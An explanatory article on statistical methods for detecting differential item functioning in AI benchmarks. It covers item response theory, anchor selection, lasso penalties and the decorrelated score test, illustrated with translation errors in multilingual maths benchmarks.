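# Testing whether AI benchmark items work differently across models, languages and prompts with the decorrelated score test

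## What it means for a benchmark item to function differently

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and a model's score on it is usually the share of questions it gets right. Comparing scores between two models, two languages or two ways of writing the prompt makes sense only if each question poses the same task in both cases. Test theorists call a violation of this condition differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when test takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly.

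The decorrelated score test is one of several statistical methods for detecting DIF. Yang Ning and Han Liu published it in 2017 as a general way to test a single parameter in a model with very many parameters. *Statistical Inference for the Penalized EM Algorithm to Test Differential Item Functioning* (Wang, Liu and Harring, 2023) adapted it to tests that people take. No study of language models appears to have used it, so using it on AI benchmarks is a proposal, and the validity of the results depends largely on whether its assumptions hold there.

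### A word problem in Swahili

If a school maths problem asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts, and its Swahili translation drops the "not", a model that reads Swahili well will count the scouts correctly and still be marked wrong, because the answer key holds the English answer. The Swahili case is invented, but *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) found the same error in the German version of MGSM. MGSM is a benchmark of 250 problems that Freda Shi and colleagues translated by hand into ten languages, including Swahili, for *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022). *PluraMath* (2026), another multilingual maths benchmark, contains a milder fault. The Russian version of a salary problem lost the word "annual", so a solver has to guess whether the question is about a month or a year.

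Some models are weaker in Swahili across the board, so a low success rate in Swahili would not by itself show that anything is wrong with the scouts problem. Peter and colleagues measured GPT OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, at 97.6% in English and 75.6% in Swahili. After they repaired the faulty questions and the script that extracts the final number from a model's reply, the figures were 99.6% and 81.2%, so most of the gap remained. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) also reports a gap for Qwen 3 32B, which scored 89.1% in English and 78.2% in Swahili. A drop of ten or twenty points on the scouts problem is therefore about what one would expect from these models. A drop from near-certain success to near-certain failure would be far larger, and it would probably affect GPT-5 too, which solved 95.2% of the Swahili problems even before the repairs. DIF is the part of the drop that a model's general weakness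 in Swahili does not explain.

A faulty text doesn't always produce DIF, though. In the German version of MGSM, one problem has "Thursday" where it should have "Tuesday". Strictly speaking, this error spoils the problem, but most models worked out the intended day and solved it.

### Ability and the three logistic models

An item is one benchmark question, scored right or wrong. A respondent is whoever answers the items, here usually one language model under one set of conditions, so GPT-5 working in English and GPT-5 working in Swahili are two respondents. Ability is the respondent's underlying skill level, which the analyst can't observe directly and has to infer from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

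Item response theory (IRT) is the family of models that does the inferring. Each model gives the chance of a correct answer from the respondent's ability and the item's properties. The simplest, the one-parameter logistic model (1PL, also known as the Rasch model), has a single property per item:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\sigma(\theta_i-b_j),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $Y_{ij}=1$ means that respondent $i$ gets item $j$ right, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's ability and $b_j$ is the item's difficulty. Both are in logits, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A respondent whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance is 73% if ability is one logit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two logits above and 27% if it is one logit below. Only the difference $\theta_i-b_j$ enters the formula, so the scale has no natural zero. This makes it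 harder to put two groups on a common scale, and the usual remedy is to use anchor items, which the analyst assumes are free of DIF.

The two-parameter model (2PL) adds discrimination, $a_j$, which sets how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger respondents:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big)$$

A model whose ability is one logit above an item's difficulty has an 88% chance of success if the item's discrimination is $a_j=2$, but only 62% if it is $a_j=0.5$. An item with very low discrimination is suspicious because being better at the subject hardly helps a model answer it correctly. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) found that many such items in AI benchmarks had the wrong answer in the key.

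The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor $c_j$ for guessing:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=c_j+(1-c_j)\,\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big)$$

With four answer options and blind guessing, $c_j$ would be about 0.25, and a respondent whose ability equals the difficulty would succeed 62.5% of the time. For a problem with a free numerical answer, $c_j$ should be close to zero. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted all three models to the answers of about a hundred language models. On MGSM, the average misfit per response (the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better) fell from 0.426 under 1PL to 0.389 under 2PL, and stayed at 0.389 under 3PL. A richer model should always fit the data at hand at least as well, so the improvement from 1PL to 2PL is not very surprising. The lack of further improvement under 3PL suggests that guessing plays little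 part in open-ended arithmetic.

All three models assume that, once ability is fixed, success on one item carries no information about success on another.

### Equal ability, unequal chances

With these models in hand the definition of DIF becomes exact. Let $\mathbf{x}$ stand for the characteristics of a respondent, such as the language of the prompt. Wang and colleagues define item $j$ as having DIF if, for some pair of different characteristics $\mathbf{x}$ and $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$,

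$$P(Y_j=1\mid\theta,\mathbf{x})\neq P(Y_j=1\mid\theta,\tilde{\mathbf{x}})$$

The definition depends on the ability $\theta$ being the same on both sides. Because $\mathbf{x}$ can hold several characteristics, the same analysis can include both language and prompt format. The simplest case has two groups, a reference group that is the baseline and a focal group that the analyst compares with it.

A real difference between groups in the distribution of ability is called impact, and it is not DIF. The made-up example below has two levels of ability, −1 and +1. In the English group, 80% of respondents are at the higher level, compared with 20% in the Swahili group.

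| Item | Group | Correct at ability −1 | Correct at ability +1 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | English | 27% | 73% | 64% |
| A | Swahili | 27% | 73% | 36% |
| B | English | 16% | 58% | 50% |
| B | Swahili | 42% | 84% | 50% |

Item A has an accuracy gap of 28 points but no DIF. Its difficulty is 0 in both languages, and the gap comes entirely from differences in ability between the groups. Item B has no accuracy gap, but its difficulty is 0.66 in English and −0.66 in Swahili, and the Swahili respondents do 26 points better at both levels of ability. Someone who looked for bad translations by sorting items by accuracy gap would inspect A and miss B.

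An item like B could easily arise. Peter and colleagues found English problems in MGSM with two defensible readings. For instance, "2 times more than" can mean twice or three times the amount. A translator may have to choose one reading, and if it matches the answer key, the translation is easier than the original. The flaw is then in the English version, but a DIF result does not show which version is flawed.

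Equal ability is hard to define across languages. A model's ability in Swahili is the level that best accounts for all its Swahili answers, so any fault that affects every Swahili item equally changes the ability estimate. For example, Gemma 3 27B scored 45.2% on the Bengali MGSM, largely because it often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals, which the scoring script did not handle. With better answer extraction and the same questions, it scored 86.4%. A DIF analysis of the first set of scores would probably have attributed most of that loss to weak maths in Bengali.

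### Shifts in difficulty and shifts in slope

DIF is uniform when the item is harder for one group by the same number of logits at every level of ability, as with item B. It is non-uniform when the discrimination differs between the groups, so that the size of the disadvantage, and perhaps its direction, depends on ability. Wang and colleagues write the 2PL model in a form that keeps these apart. For two groups, with $x=0$ for the reference group and $x=1$ for the focal group, it reads

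$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=(d_j+\beta_{0j}x)+(a_j+\beta_{1j}x)\,\theta$$

where $d_j=-a_jb_j$ is the item's intercept. If $\beta_{1j}$ is zero and $\beta_{0j}$ is not, the DIF is uniform and the difficulty moves by $-\beta_{0j}/a_j$. If $\beta_{1j}$ is not zero, the DIF is non-uniform. The item has no DIF when both are zero.

Non-uniform DIF can be present even when overall accuracies match. Suppose an item has difficulty 0 in both languages, but discrimination 1 in English and 0.4 in Swahili. At ability −2, the chance of a correct answer is 12% in English and 31% in Swahili. At ability +2, it is 88% in English and 69% in Swahili, and at ability 0 it is the same in both. If abilities in both groups are spread symmetrically around zero, the differences below and above zero cancel, and the overall accuracies are equal.

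Translation faults could plausibly produce either kind. If only the stronger models can work around a wrong weekday, the fault makes the item much harder for weak respondents but no harder for strong ones, which is a non-uniform effect. In the scouts problem, the better a respondent understands the Swahili sentence, the more likely it is to answer the wrong question, so the item's curve may be flat or even slope downwards. A difficulty shift alone describes such an item poorly, but Dhar and colleagues searched only for difficulty shifts when they flagged between a third and a half of the items in two translated benchmarks.

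### Which groups matter for AI

Besides language, two other groupings matter for AI benchmarks. One is the model family. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, sorted thousands of models by name into Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral/Mixtral and Phi, and looked for items that favour one family after allowing for general capability. Training data is an obvious possible cause. If one family's training data included an item, or a near copy of it, the item is easier for that family than the family's general capability implies.

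The other is the prompt format, which here includes both how the evaluator presents an item and how they extract the answer. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* that models of similar accuracy can succeed on different items, and they compare such format choices across four benchmarks. A format choice can affect only some of the items. For example, the MGSM scoring script treated a full stop as a decimal point, so when a model answering in French wrote two thousand as "2.000", the script read it as 2. This error doesn't affect a problem whose answer is 12, because 12 has no thousands separator.

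Comparing languages or formats has a practical advantage over comparing model families, because the same model can answer an item in both languages or both formats and so serve as its own comparison. Comparing families, such as Qwen and Llama, requires different models.

### Tests, and what they came from

Sampled responses rarely match exactly between groups, even when an item has no DIF, so the analyst needs a rule for telling DIF from chance. The null hypothesis is that the item has no DIF ($\beta_{0j}=\beta_{1j}=0$). The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis and the rest of the model are true, of a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one. If it falls below a chosen level, commonly 5%, the analyst flags the item. Flagging an item that has no DIF is a Type I error. At the 5% level, a benchmark of 250 items with no DIF would still produce about a dozen of these errors.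 Power is the probability of flagging an item that does have DIF, and it grows with the size of the DIF and the number of respondents.

A small p-value does not necessarily mean a large effect. According to *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003), ETS, the American testing organisation, sorts questions into three categories by both the size of the difference and its statistical significance. Test assemblers may use a question from the worst category only if the test specification needs it and reviewers judge that the cause is not bias.

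That last condition goes back to the origin of DIF analysis in the worry that exams treat some groups of people unfairly. According to Geisinger, in *The History of Bias Assessment in Educational and Psychological Testing*, there was hardly any research on test fairness before the early 1960s. Zieky stresses that DIF does not prove bias. On a licensing test for nurses, women may find a question about breast cancer easier than men of equal overall knowledge do, but the question is still fair because every nurse ought to know the answer. Geometry questions in a test that is mostly algebra can show DIF merely because the total score matches people on algebra. Benchmarks that mix subjects can show the same effect. Zheng and Yang likewise do not interpret their family differences as unfairness.

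AI evaluators have since adopted IRT, using it both to choose items and to rank models. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, argued for measuring underlying abilities instead of scores on particular tasks. Hofmann and colleagues fitted 2PL models to results from 102 language models. They then tested further models adaptively, each time picking the item with the largest value of $a_j^2P(1-P)$, the information it carries about the model's ability, and reported estimated ability instead of accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, this method predicted the models' ranks on a second benchmark better than random selection did, with less noise and a fiftieth of the items.

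A bad item affects the ability estimate more in short tests of this kind. Under the 1PL model, if $n$ items are about equally informative, an unnoticed difficulty shift in one of them moves the estimate by roughly the shift divided by $n$. Item B's shift of 1.32 logits would therefore move it by about 0.13 logits in a test of ten items and 0.005 in a test of 250. Shifts in the same direction add up, so 25 such items among the 250 would move the estimate as much as one among ten.

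## Why item differences need a fixed point, and what the lasso does about it

The only evidence of a respondent's ability is its answers to the same items that might have DIF. The difficulty this causes is already visible in the 1PL model. If every item is one logit harder in Swahili, the chance of a correct answer is

$$\sigma\big(\theta-(b_j+1)\big)=\sigma\big((\theta-1)-b_j\big)$$

The left side describes a translation that made every item one logit harder, and the right side describes a flawless translation with respondents who are one logit less able in Swahili. The two sides are equal for every item, so both explanations predict the same data, and collecting more answers will not distinguish them. Statisticians call such a model "not identified". Having the same language model answer in both languages doesn't solve the problem, because its ability in Swahili is a separate unknown.

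In the 2PL model, shifting a group's ability by $c$ logits is equivalent to changing each item's intercept by $a_jc$. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, cite a theorem that this shift is the only ambiguity when all DIF is uniform and there are at least three items. If discriminations can also differ between groups, the width of the scale is ambiguous too. For example, halving every discrimination in Swahili has the same effect as halving the spread of abilities there.

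### Two readings of the same five gaps

Suppose an analyst fits the 1PL model to the English and the Swahili answers separately, setting the average ability to zero each time, and then subtracts each item's English difficulty from its Swahili difficulty. For five items the gaps are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.7 logits. Each gap is a sum of two parts:

$$g_j=c+\Delta_j$$

Here $c$ is how far the Swahili group's average ability lies below the English group's, and $\Delta_j$ is the item's DIF, which is positive if the item is harder in Swahili. There are five gaps and six unknowns, so the analyst can choose any value of $c$ and adjust the DIF to match.

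| Ability difference $c$ | DIF of items 1 to 4 | DIF of item 5 | Items with DIF | Total size of DIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 each | 1.7 | 5 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1.7 | −1.2 each | 0 | 4 | 4.8 |

Most people would choose the middle row, because one bad translation is more believable than four items that all happen to be 1.2 logits easier in Swahili. This choice assumes that few items have DIF, which is called the sparsity assumption. Many methods minimise the total size of the DIF rather than the number of items that have it. Under the 1PL model, the value of $c$ that does this is the median of the gaps, which is 0.5 here.

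Now suppose the translator made the same kind of mistake in three of the five items, so that three of the gaps are 1.7. The true ability difference is still 0.5, but the median gap is now 1.7. Using 1.7 as the ability difference gives a total DIF of 2.4, against 3.6 for the true value, so the rule overstates the difference by 1.2 logits. It leaves all three mistranslated items unflagged and flags the two sound ones as too easy in Swahili.

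*Anchor Point Selection* (Strobl, Kopf and colleagues, 2021) simulated this situation by giving 60% of the items the same amount of DIF in favour of one group. For most of the methods compared, false flags rose sharply and correct detections fell just as sharply. Strobl, Kopf and colleagues argue that this is not really a failure, because either cluster of items could equally well be the DIF-free one, and they recommend reporting both solutions. That seems right when the two clusters measure different skills, but it is less convincing for a translated benchmark, where someone can read the items and find out which ones are wrong.

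Chen and colleagues show that, under the 1PL model, it is enough for more than half the items to be free of DIF. Under the 2PL model, the guarantee requires a DIF-free share above $\rho/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the ratio of the largest discrimination to the smallest. That is two-thirds for a ratio of 2 and 80% for a ratio of 4. Hofmann and colleagues found that AI benchmarks contain many items with very low discrimination, so the ratio could easily be 20 and the required share 95%. This is a worst case, however. The exact answer is a weighted median of the items' shifts, in which items with low discrimination count for little. The rule can also succeed with fewer DIF-free items if some DIF favours one group and some favours the other.

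Translation faults probably don't balance in this way, since most mistakes make an item harder. Dhar and colleagues flagged up to half of the items, which is uncomfortably close to the limit, although any such count depends on how the analyst fixed the scale. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, list widespread or one-directional DIF among the field's unsolved problems. When plausible assumptions lead to different results, they recommend reporting the disagreement instead of picking the model that fits best.

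The difference between two gaps doesn't depend on $c$, so even without such an assumption, the data show that item 5 became 1.2 logits harder relative to item 1, but we can't tell from them which of the two items changed.

### Anchors and purification

Choosing an anchor item fixes $c$. If item 1 is the anchor, $c$ is 0.5 and the other four DIF values follow. If item 5 is the anchor, $c$ is 1.7 and four sound items appear to have DIF. If items 1 and 5 are both anchors, with their average DIF set to zero, $c$ is 1.1 and all five items appear to have DIF of 0.6 logits in one direction or the other.

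Test developers rarely know in advance which items are clean, so they often test each item against all the others. In the example with one bad item, this gives the correct result for item 5, 1.2 logits. But each of the other four is compared with a set that includes item 5 and has an average gap of 0.8, so it appears to be 0.3 logits too easy. As the number of respondents grows, the margin of error shrinks but this error does not, so a false flag becomes more likely. Strobl and colleagues tested a variant that ranks the items this way and keeps the four cleanest-looking ones as anchors. When 40% of the items had DIF in the same direction, its false alarm rate rose with the sample size to as much as 25%, against a nominal 5%.

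The choice can matter just as much with real data. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) compared two groups of students on an exam and found that the choice of anchor strongly influenced the item test results, with no obvious way to choose. It then used a criterion from Strobl and colleagues based on the Gini index, which economists use to measure how unequally wealth is distributed. Here the index is high when a few items have most of the DIF, so the criterion also favors sparsity. In the five-item example, the index is 0.8 for $c=0.5$ and 0.2 for $c=1.7$.

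In iterative purification, the analyst tests every item against the current anchors, removes the flagged items from the anchor set, and repeats until the set stops changing. In the example with one bad item, suppose the analyst removes any item that is off by more than 0.75 logits. Item 5 is removed in the first round, and the other four agree perfectly in the second.

With three bad items out of five, the same procedure reaches the wrong answer. In the first round, each sound item is compared with an average gap of 1.4 and looks 0.9 logits too easy, while each bad item is compared with an average of 1.1 and looks only 0.6 too hard. The procedure therefore removes the two sound items. The three bad items all have the same gap, so the procedure then stops. As Wallin and Huang note, convergence does not establish that the anchors are free of DIF.

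Purification can also go wrong when most items are clean. According to Chen and colleagues, the result may depend on the initial anchor set and on whether the procedure adds or removes items. *Using restricted factor analysis to select anchor items* compared selection strategies by simulation, and in most conditions the iterative procedure produced the most contaminated anchor sets. Keeping only the 20% of items with the least apparent DIF led to less contamination, 0.68% overall. However, a shorter anchor set links the two scales less precisely.

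This problem has already come up in at least one AI evaluation. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) selected its anchor items with a DIF statistic computed from the same data, then checked the choice against two methods that match respondents on total score. The anchors showed less DIF than the rejected candidates, with a median statistic of 20.0 against 51.8 on one of the methods. But the methods agreed only loosely on how to rank the items, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.24. The total score is also not an independent standard, because, as *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees* points out, it is a good basis for matching only if no item has DIF or the DIF cancels out.

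### A model in which everything can differ

Regularised DIF detection dispenses with a separate search for anchors. It starts from a model in which any item may have DIF, and estimates all the DIF parameters at once under a penalty that sets many of them to zero. Wang and colleagues use the moderated nonlinear factor analysis model (MNLFA), which extends their two-group formula to any number of characteristics $\mathbf{x}$. The log-odds of a correct answer are $\alpha_j(\mathbf{x})+\beta_j(\mathbf{x})\,\theta$, with an intercept function and a slope function for each item:

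$$\alpha_j(\mathbf{x})=d_j+\boldsymbol\beta_{0j}^{\top}\mathbf{x},\qquad \beta_j(\mathbf{x})=a_j+\boldsymbol\beta_{1j}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

Ability also depends on $\mathbf{x}$, following a normal distribution with mean $\boldsymbol\gamma^{\top}\mathbf{x}$ and variance $\exp(\boldsymbol\delta^{\top}\mathbf{x})$. Therefore, $\boldsymbol\gamma$ and $\boldsymbol\delta$ represent impact, while $\boldsymbol\beta_{0j}$ and $\boldsymbol\beta_{1j}$ still represent DIF.

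For a benchmark, $\mathbf{x}$ might have one entry for Swahili, one for a terse prompt format and one for their product. The product captures an item that is unusually hard only when a terse prompt is combined with Swahili. The analyst must choose in advance which products to include.

The number of parameters, $2J+2JK+2K$ for $J$ items and $K$ characteristics, grows quickly. For MGSM, coding each of the ten translations against English gives $K=10$ and 5,520 parameters, of which 5,000 are for DIF.

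### The lasso penalty and how to fit it

The lasso adds a charge for the absolute size of every DIF parameter. The estimates minimise

$$-\ell_n(\boldsymbol\xi)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(\|\boldsymbol\beta_{0j}\|_1+\|\boldsymbol\beta_{1j}\|_1\big)$$

where $\boldsymbol\xi$ stands for all the parameters, $\ell_n$ is the average log-likelihood per respondent, $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

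An absolute-value penalty can produce exact zeros because it pulls on a parameter with the same force however small the parameter is. A squared penalty pulls less and less as the parameter approaches zero and so almost never gets it there. In the simplest case, with a single parameter whose ordinary estimate is $z$ and a suitably scaled likelihood, the lasso estimate is

$$\mathrm{sign}(z)\max(|z|-\lambda,\,0)$$

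With $\lambda=0.3$, an estimate of 0.2 becomes 0 and an estimate of 1.2 becomes 0.9.

The penalty also fixes the scale. It applies to DIF but not to the mean abilities, so a difference that all items share can be attributed to impact without increasing the penalty. In the example with one bad item, the penalty is smaller for an ability difference of 0.5, which leaves total DIF of 1.2, than for one of 1.7, which leaves 4.8. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) makes the same point about a related model, where sparsity both selects the DIF items and identifies the model.

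Chen and colleagues show that, when the solution is unique and changes smoothly with $\lambda$, the lasso estimate approaches the one with the smallest total DIF as $\lambda$ goes to zero. The lasso can therefore go wrong in the same way as the median rule when most items share a fault. It also minimises the total size of the DIF rather than the number of items with DIF, which can lead to a different answer. For gaps of −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, minimising the total puts the ability difference at 0.5 and leaves four items with DIF, although −0.5 or 1.5 would leave only three.

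Because nobody observes ability directly, Wang and colleagues fit the model with a penalised version of the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps:

1. In the E-step, the algorithm takes a grid of possible abilities and computes how probable each one is for each respondent, given the respondent's answers and the current parameter values.
2. In the M-step, it uses these probabilities as weights. It updates the means and variances of ability, and then fits a penalised logistic regression for each item, with every respondent entering once for each point on the grid.

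The quantity being minimised never increases from one round to the next, but the algorithm may stop at a local minimum.

The analyst repeats this procedure for many values of $\lambda$ and usually keeps the fit with the best Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favors a close fit and few parameters. In a pilot study, Wang and colleagues found that BIC chose too small a $\lambda$ when DIF was large, which led to too many false positives, even with 5,000 respondents. They suspect that bias from the penalty distorts the BIC.

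### How it compares with likelihood ratio tests

Belzak and Bauer (2020), in *Improving the Assessment of Measurement Invariance*, compared the lasso with a standard likelihood ratio procedure, which frees the parameters of one item at a time, using all the other items as anchors, and checks whether the fit improves significantly. For the lasso, they chose $\lambda$ by BIC, refitted the chosen model without the penalty, and flagged only the DIF effects that were significant at the 5% level.

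The simulated tests had 6 or 12 items and 250, 500 or 1,000 respondents in two equal groups that differed in average ability. One item, a third of the items or half of them had DIF. With 1,000 respondents and large DIF in three of six items, the likelihood ratio procedure had a false positive rate of 69%. The lasso with the significance filter had a false positive rate of at most 11% in every condition.

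The difference is large, but it comes from the conditions least suited to all-other anchoring. When only one item had DIF, the likelihood ratio procedure made few false flags and detected more of the real DIF in most conditions. The simulated conditions were also fairly favorable to the sparsity assumption. In the six-item test with large DIF, the three affected intercepts moved by −1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the DIF partly canceled out. A translation whose faults all make items harder would be a tougher case.

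Belzak and Bauer also compared the two methods on real data where the right answer was partly known. The 854 students in the data filled in a questionnaire about alcohol problems, either in its original wording or with 9 of the 17 questions reworded. Each student received one version at random, so the unchanged questions should not show DIF. The lasso flagged four reworded questions and one unchanged one, while the likelihood ratio procedure flagged five reworded and two unchanged. This fits the simulation, but a difference of one question in each group is weak evidence.

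Their software could take a week or more to work through the values of $\lambda$, which limited it to tests of 10 to 20 items. The EM algorithm that Wang and colleagues use is better suited to long tests, although their simulation had only 12 items.

### Penalties for many groups

With more than two groups, the ordinary lasso compares every focal group with one reference group. If English is the reference for MGSM, the penalty never compares Swahili with Bengali directly. Lyu, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Detecting Differential Item Functioning across Multiple Groups Using Group Pairwise Penalty*, point out that the choice of reference can change which items the method flags. They penalise the differences between all pairs of groups instead:

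$$\lambda\sum_j\sum_{m<n}\big[J_\tau(a_{jm}-a_{jn})+J_\tau(b_{jm}-b_{jn})\big],\qquad J_\tau(d)=\min(|d|,\tau)$$

In this formula, $a_{jm}$ and $b_{jm}$ are the slope and the negative intercept of item $j$ in group $m$. Eleven languages make 55 pairs. The cap $\tau$ stops the penalty from increasing once a difference is large, so the penalty doesn't shrink large, genuine DIF.

The cap considerably reduced false positives in a simulation with three groups of 500 respondents and ten items, four of which had DIF. The pairwise method found false intercept differences in 33% of the comparisons on clean items without the cap, and in 3% with it. With ten groups of 500 and again four affected items, the capped method found 91% of the real intercept differences but only 35% of the real slope differences.

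Comparing all pairs of groups may require more sparsity than comparing each group with a reference. Suppose that 30% of the items have DIF in Swahili and a different 30% have it in Bengali, both relative to English. Most items are clean in each language, but 60% of all items differ between Swahili and Bengali. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025) shows that alignment, an older method that also compares pairs of groups, needs a strictly stronger sparsity condition than the paper's own method. The same concern plausibly applies to a pairwise penalty.

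*Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, introduces another penalty, the group exponential lasso. It penalizes the DIF parameters of each item together, so evidence of DIF in some groups makes the method more sensitive to DIF in the others. In the dissertation's simulations, it found small effects in single groups that the ordinary lasso missed. The dissertation also extends the analysis of group differences to language models, with prompt configurations as the groups.

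### What the lasso leaves open

Even if the sparsity assumption holds, a lasso fit does not provide a valid test of whether a particular item has DIF. Its estimates are too small, as the drop from 1.2 to 0.9 illustrates. *Identification of sources of DIF using covariates in patient-reported outcome measures* found in simulations that a lasso method always underestimated the DIF parameters. Refitting without the penalty reduces this bias, but it treats the selected items as if the analyst had chosen them before seeing the data. Belzak and Bauer describe their own p-values as incorrect because they used the same data to choose the effects and to test them.

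Ordinary p-values and confidence intervals also assume that estimates are roughly normally distributed around the true value, but a lasso estimate can be exactly zero in a large share of samples. Wang and colleagues found that this problem persisted after refitting. Across simulated samples, the estimates of some real DIF effects had one peak at zero, where the lasso had dropped the effect, and another away from zero.

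A parameter that the lasso sets to zero has no standard error, so the analyst can't tell whether the item has no DIF or there were too few respondents to detect it. This matters a great deal for a benchmark with only a few dozen models.

It is also unclear whether the lasso selects the right items, even in very large samples. In linear regression, selecting the right variables almost always requires the irrepresentable condition, which roughly means that the variables that matter must not predict the irrelevant ones too well. For example, suppose two uncorrelated variables have positive effects, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with a third variable that has no effect. The two correlations sum to 1.2, but the condition requires a sum below 1, so the lasso can keep selecting the third variable however much data there is.

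DIF parameters are probably hard to separate in a similar way, because changing the group's ability and the other items' intercepts can partly reproduce the effect of changing one item's intercept. Chen and colleagues could not say when the condition holds for DIF models. *Latent Impact and Differential Item Functioning Analysis for Asymmetric IRT Models* (2026) uses a lasso of this kind for groups that the analyst does not observe, and it still calls checking the corresponding conditions an open problem.

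Chen and colleagues responded with a median-based estimator with confidence intervals. Wang and colleagues developed the decorrelated score test, which does not require the lasso to select the right items. Both methods still need an assumption such as sparsity to fix the scale, because no test can distinguish a less able group from a benchmark that is uniformly harder for that group.

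## How the decorrelated score test works

The lasso estimates all the DIF parameters at once, whereas the decorrelated score test takes them one at a time. The parameter being tested is the focal parameter, $\psi$. The others, which the analyst must also estimate, are the nuisance parameters, $\boldsymbol\eta$. In the MGSM model with 5,520 parameters, $\psi$ could be the change in the scouts problem's intercept in Swahili, and $\boldsymbol\eta$ would be the other 5,519. The null hypothesis is $\psi=0$. *A General Theory of Hypothesis Tests and Confidence Regions* (Ning and Liu, 2017) gives conditions under which the test is valid even if the parameters far outnumber the respondents.

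### The score and the information matrix

Let $L(\psi,\boldsymbol\eta)$ be the negative log-likelihood averaged over the $n$ respondents, so a smaller $L$ means a better fit. The score of the focal parameter, $\nabla_\psi L$, is the slope of $L$ with respect to $\psi$. If it is negative, raising $\psi$ slightly would improve the fit, and if it is zero, a small change in either direction would barely affect it. The vector $\nabla_\eta L$ contains the scores of the nuisance parameters.

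The information matrix $\mathbf I$ contains the expected second derivatives of $L$, so it measures how quickly the scores change as the parameters change. It has an entry for the focal parameter, $I_{\psi\psi}$, a block for the nuisance parameters, $\mathbf I_{\eta\eta}$, and a cross block, $\mathbf I_{\psi\eta}$. When the model is correct, $\mathbf I$ is also the covariance matrix of a single respondent's contributions to the scores. If the cross block is nonzero, an error in the nuisance parameters therefore changes the focal score, but the nuisance scores also help predict the focal score. The decorrelated score test uses this prediction to cancel the effect of the error.

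In C. R. Rao's classical score test, the analyst fits the model with $\psi$ fixed at 0 and computes the focal score at that fit. This slope should be close to zero if $\psi$ is 0 and steep if it isn't, because the constraint then keeps the fit away from its best point. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that Rao's test needs only this restricted fit, while a Wald test needs an estimate of $\psi$ from the unrestricted model and a likelihood ratio test compares the restricted and unrestricted fits.

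With few parameters and many respondents, the focal score has a known distribution under the null hypothesis:

$$\sqrt n\,\nabla_\psi L(0,\hat{\boldsymbol\eta}_0)\;\approx\;N(0,\,I_{\psi|\eta}),\qquad I_{\psi|\eta}=I_{\psi\psi}-\mathbf I_{\psi\eta}\,\mathbf I_{\eta\eta}^{-1}\,\mathbf I_{\eta\psi}$$

Here $\hat{\boldsymbol\eta}_0$ is the maximum likelihood estimate of the nuisance parameters when $\psi=0$. $I_{\psi|\eta}$ is the partial information, which measures how much a respondent's answers reveal about $\psi$ when $\boldsymbol\eta$ is also unknown. Dividing the left side by $\sqrt{I_{\psi|\eta}}$ gives a standard normal variable, and the analyst rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if this variable falls outside ±1.96.

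### What goes wrong with lasso estimates

With thousands of nuisance parameters, the maximum likelihood estimate may not approach the truth as data accumulate. *Distributed Estimation and Inference with Statistical Guarantees* (2015) traces the failure of Rao's test to the inverse of $\mathbf I_{\eta\eta}$. If there are more parameters than respondents, the usual estimate of that matrix generally has no inverse. The lasso can still give good estimates, so it is tempting to plug them into Rao's formula. Ning and Liu use a Taylor expansion to show why this doesn't work. For any estimate $\tilde{\boldsymbol\eta}$ and true value $\boldsymbol\eta^*$,

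$$\sqrt n\,\nabla_\psi L(0,\tilde{\boldsymbol\eta})=\sqrt n\,\nabla_\psi L(0,\boldsymbol\eta^*)+\sqrt n\,\nabla^2_{\psi\eta}L(0,\boldsymbol\eta^*)\,(\tilde{\boldsymbol\eta}-\boldsymbol\eta^*)+\text{remainder}$$

The first term on the right is approximately normal by the central limit theorem. The middle term is the estimation error multiplied by the cross information and by $\sqrt n$. For the lasso, this term doesn't converge to zero as $n$ grows, and it has no tractable distribution.

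Suppose there are one nuisance parameter and 900 respondents, and the information matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere. At the true value of $\eta$, the focal score multiplied by $\sqrt{900}=30$ has a standard deviation of 1. If the estimate of $\eta$ is too high by 0.1, the middle term adds $30\times0.6\times0.1=1.8$. The analyst then compares a variable centered on 1.8 with a normal distribution centered on 0, and rejects a true null hypothesis about 44% of the time instead of 5%.

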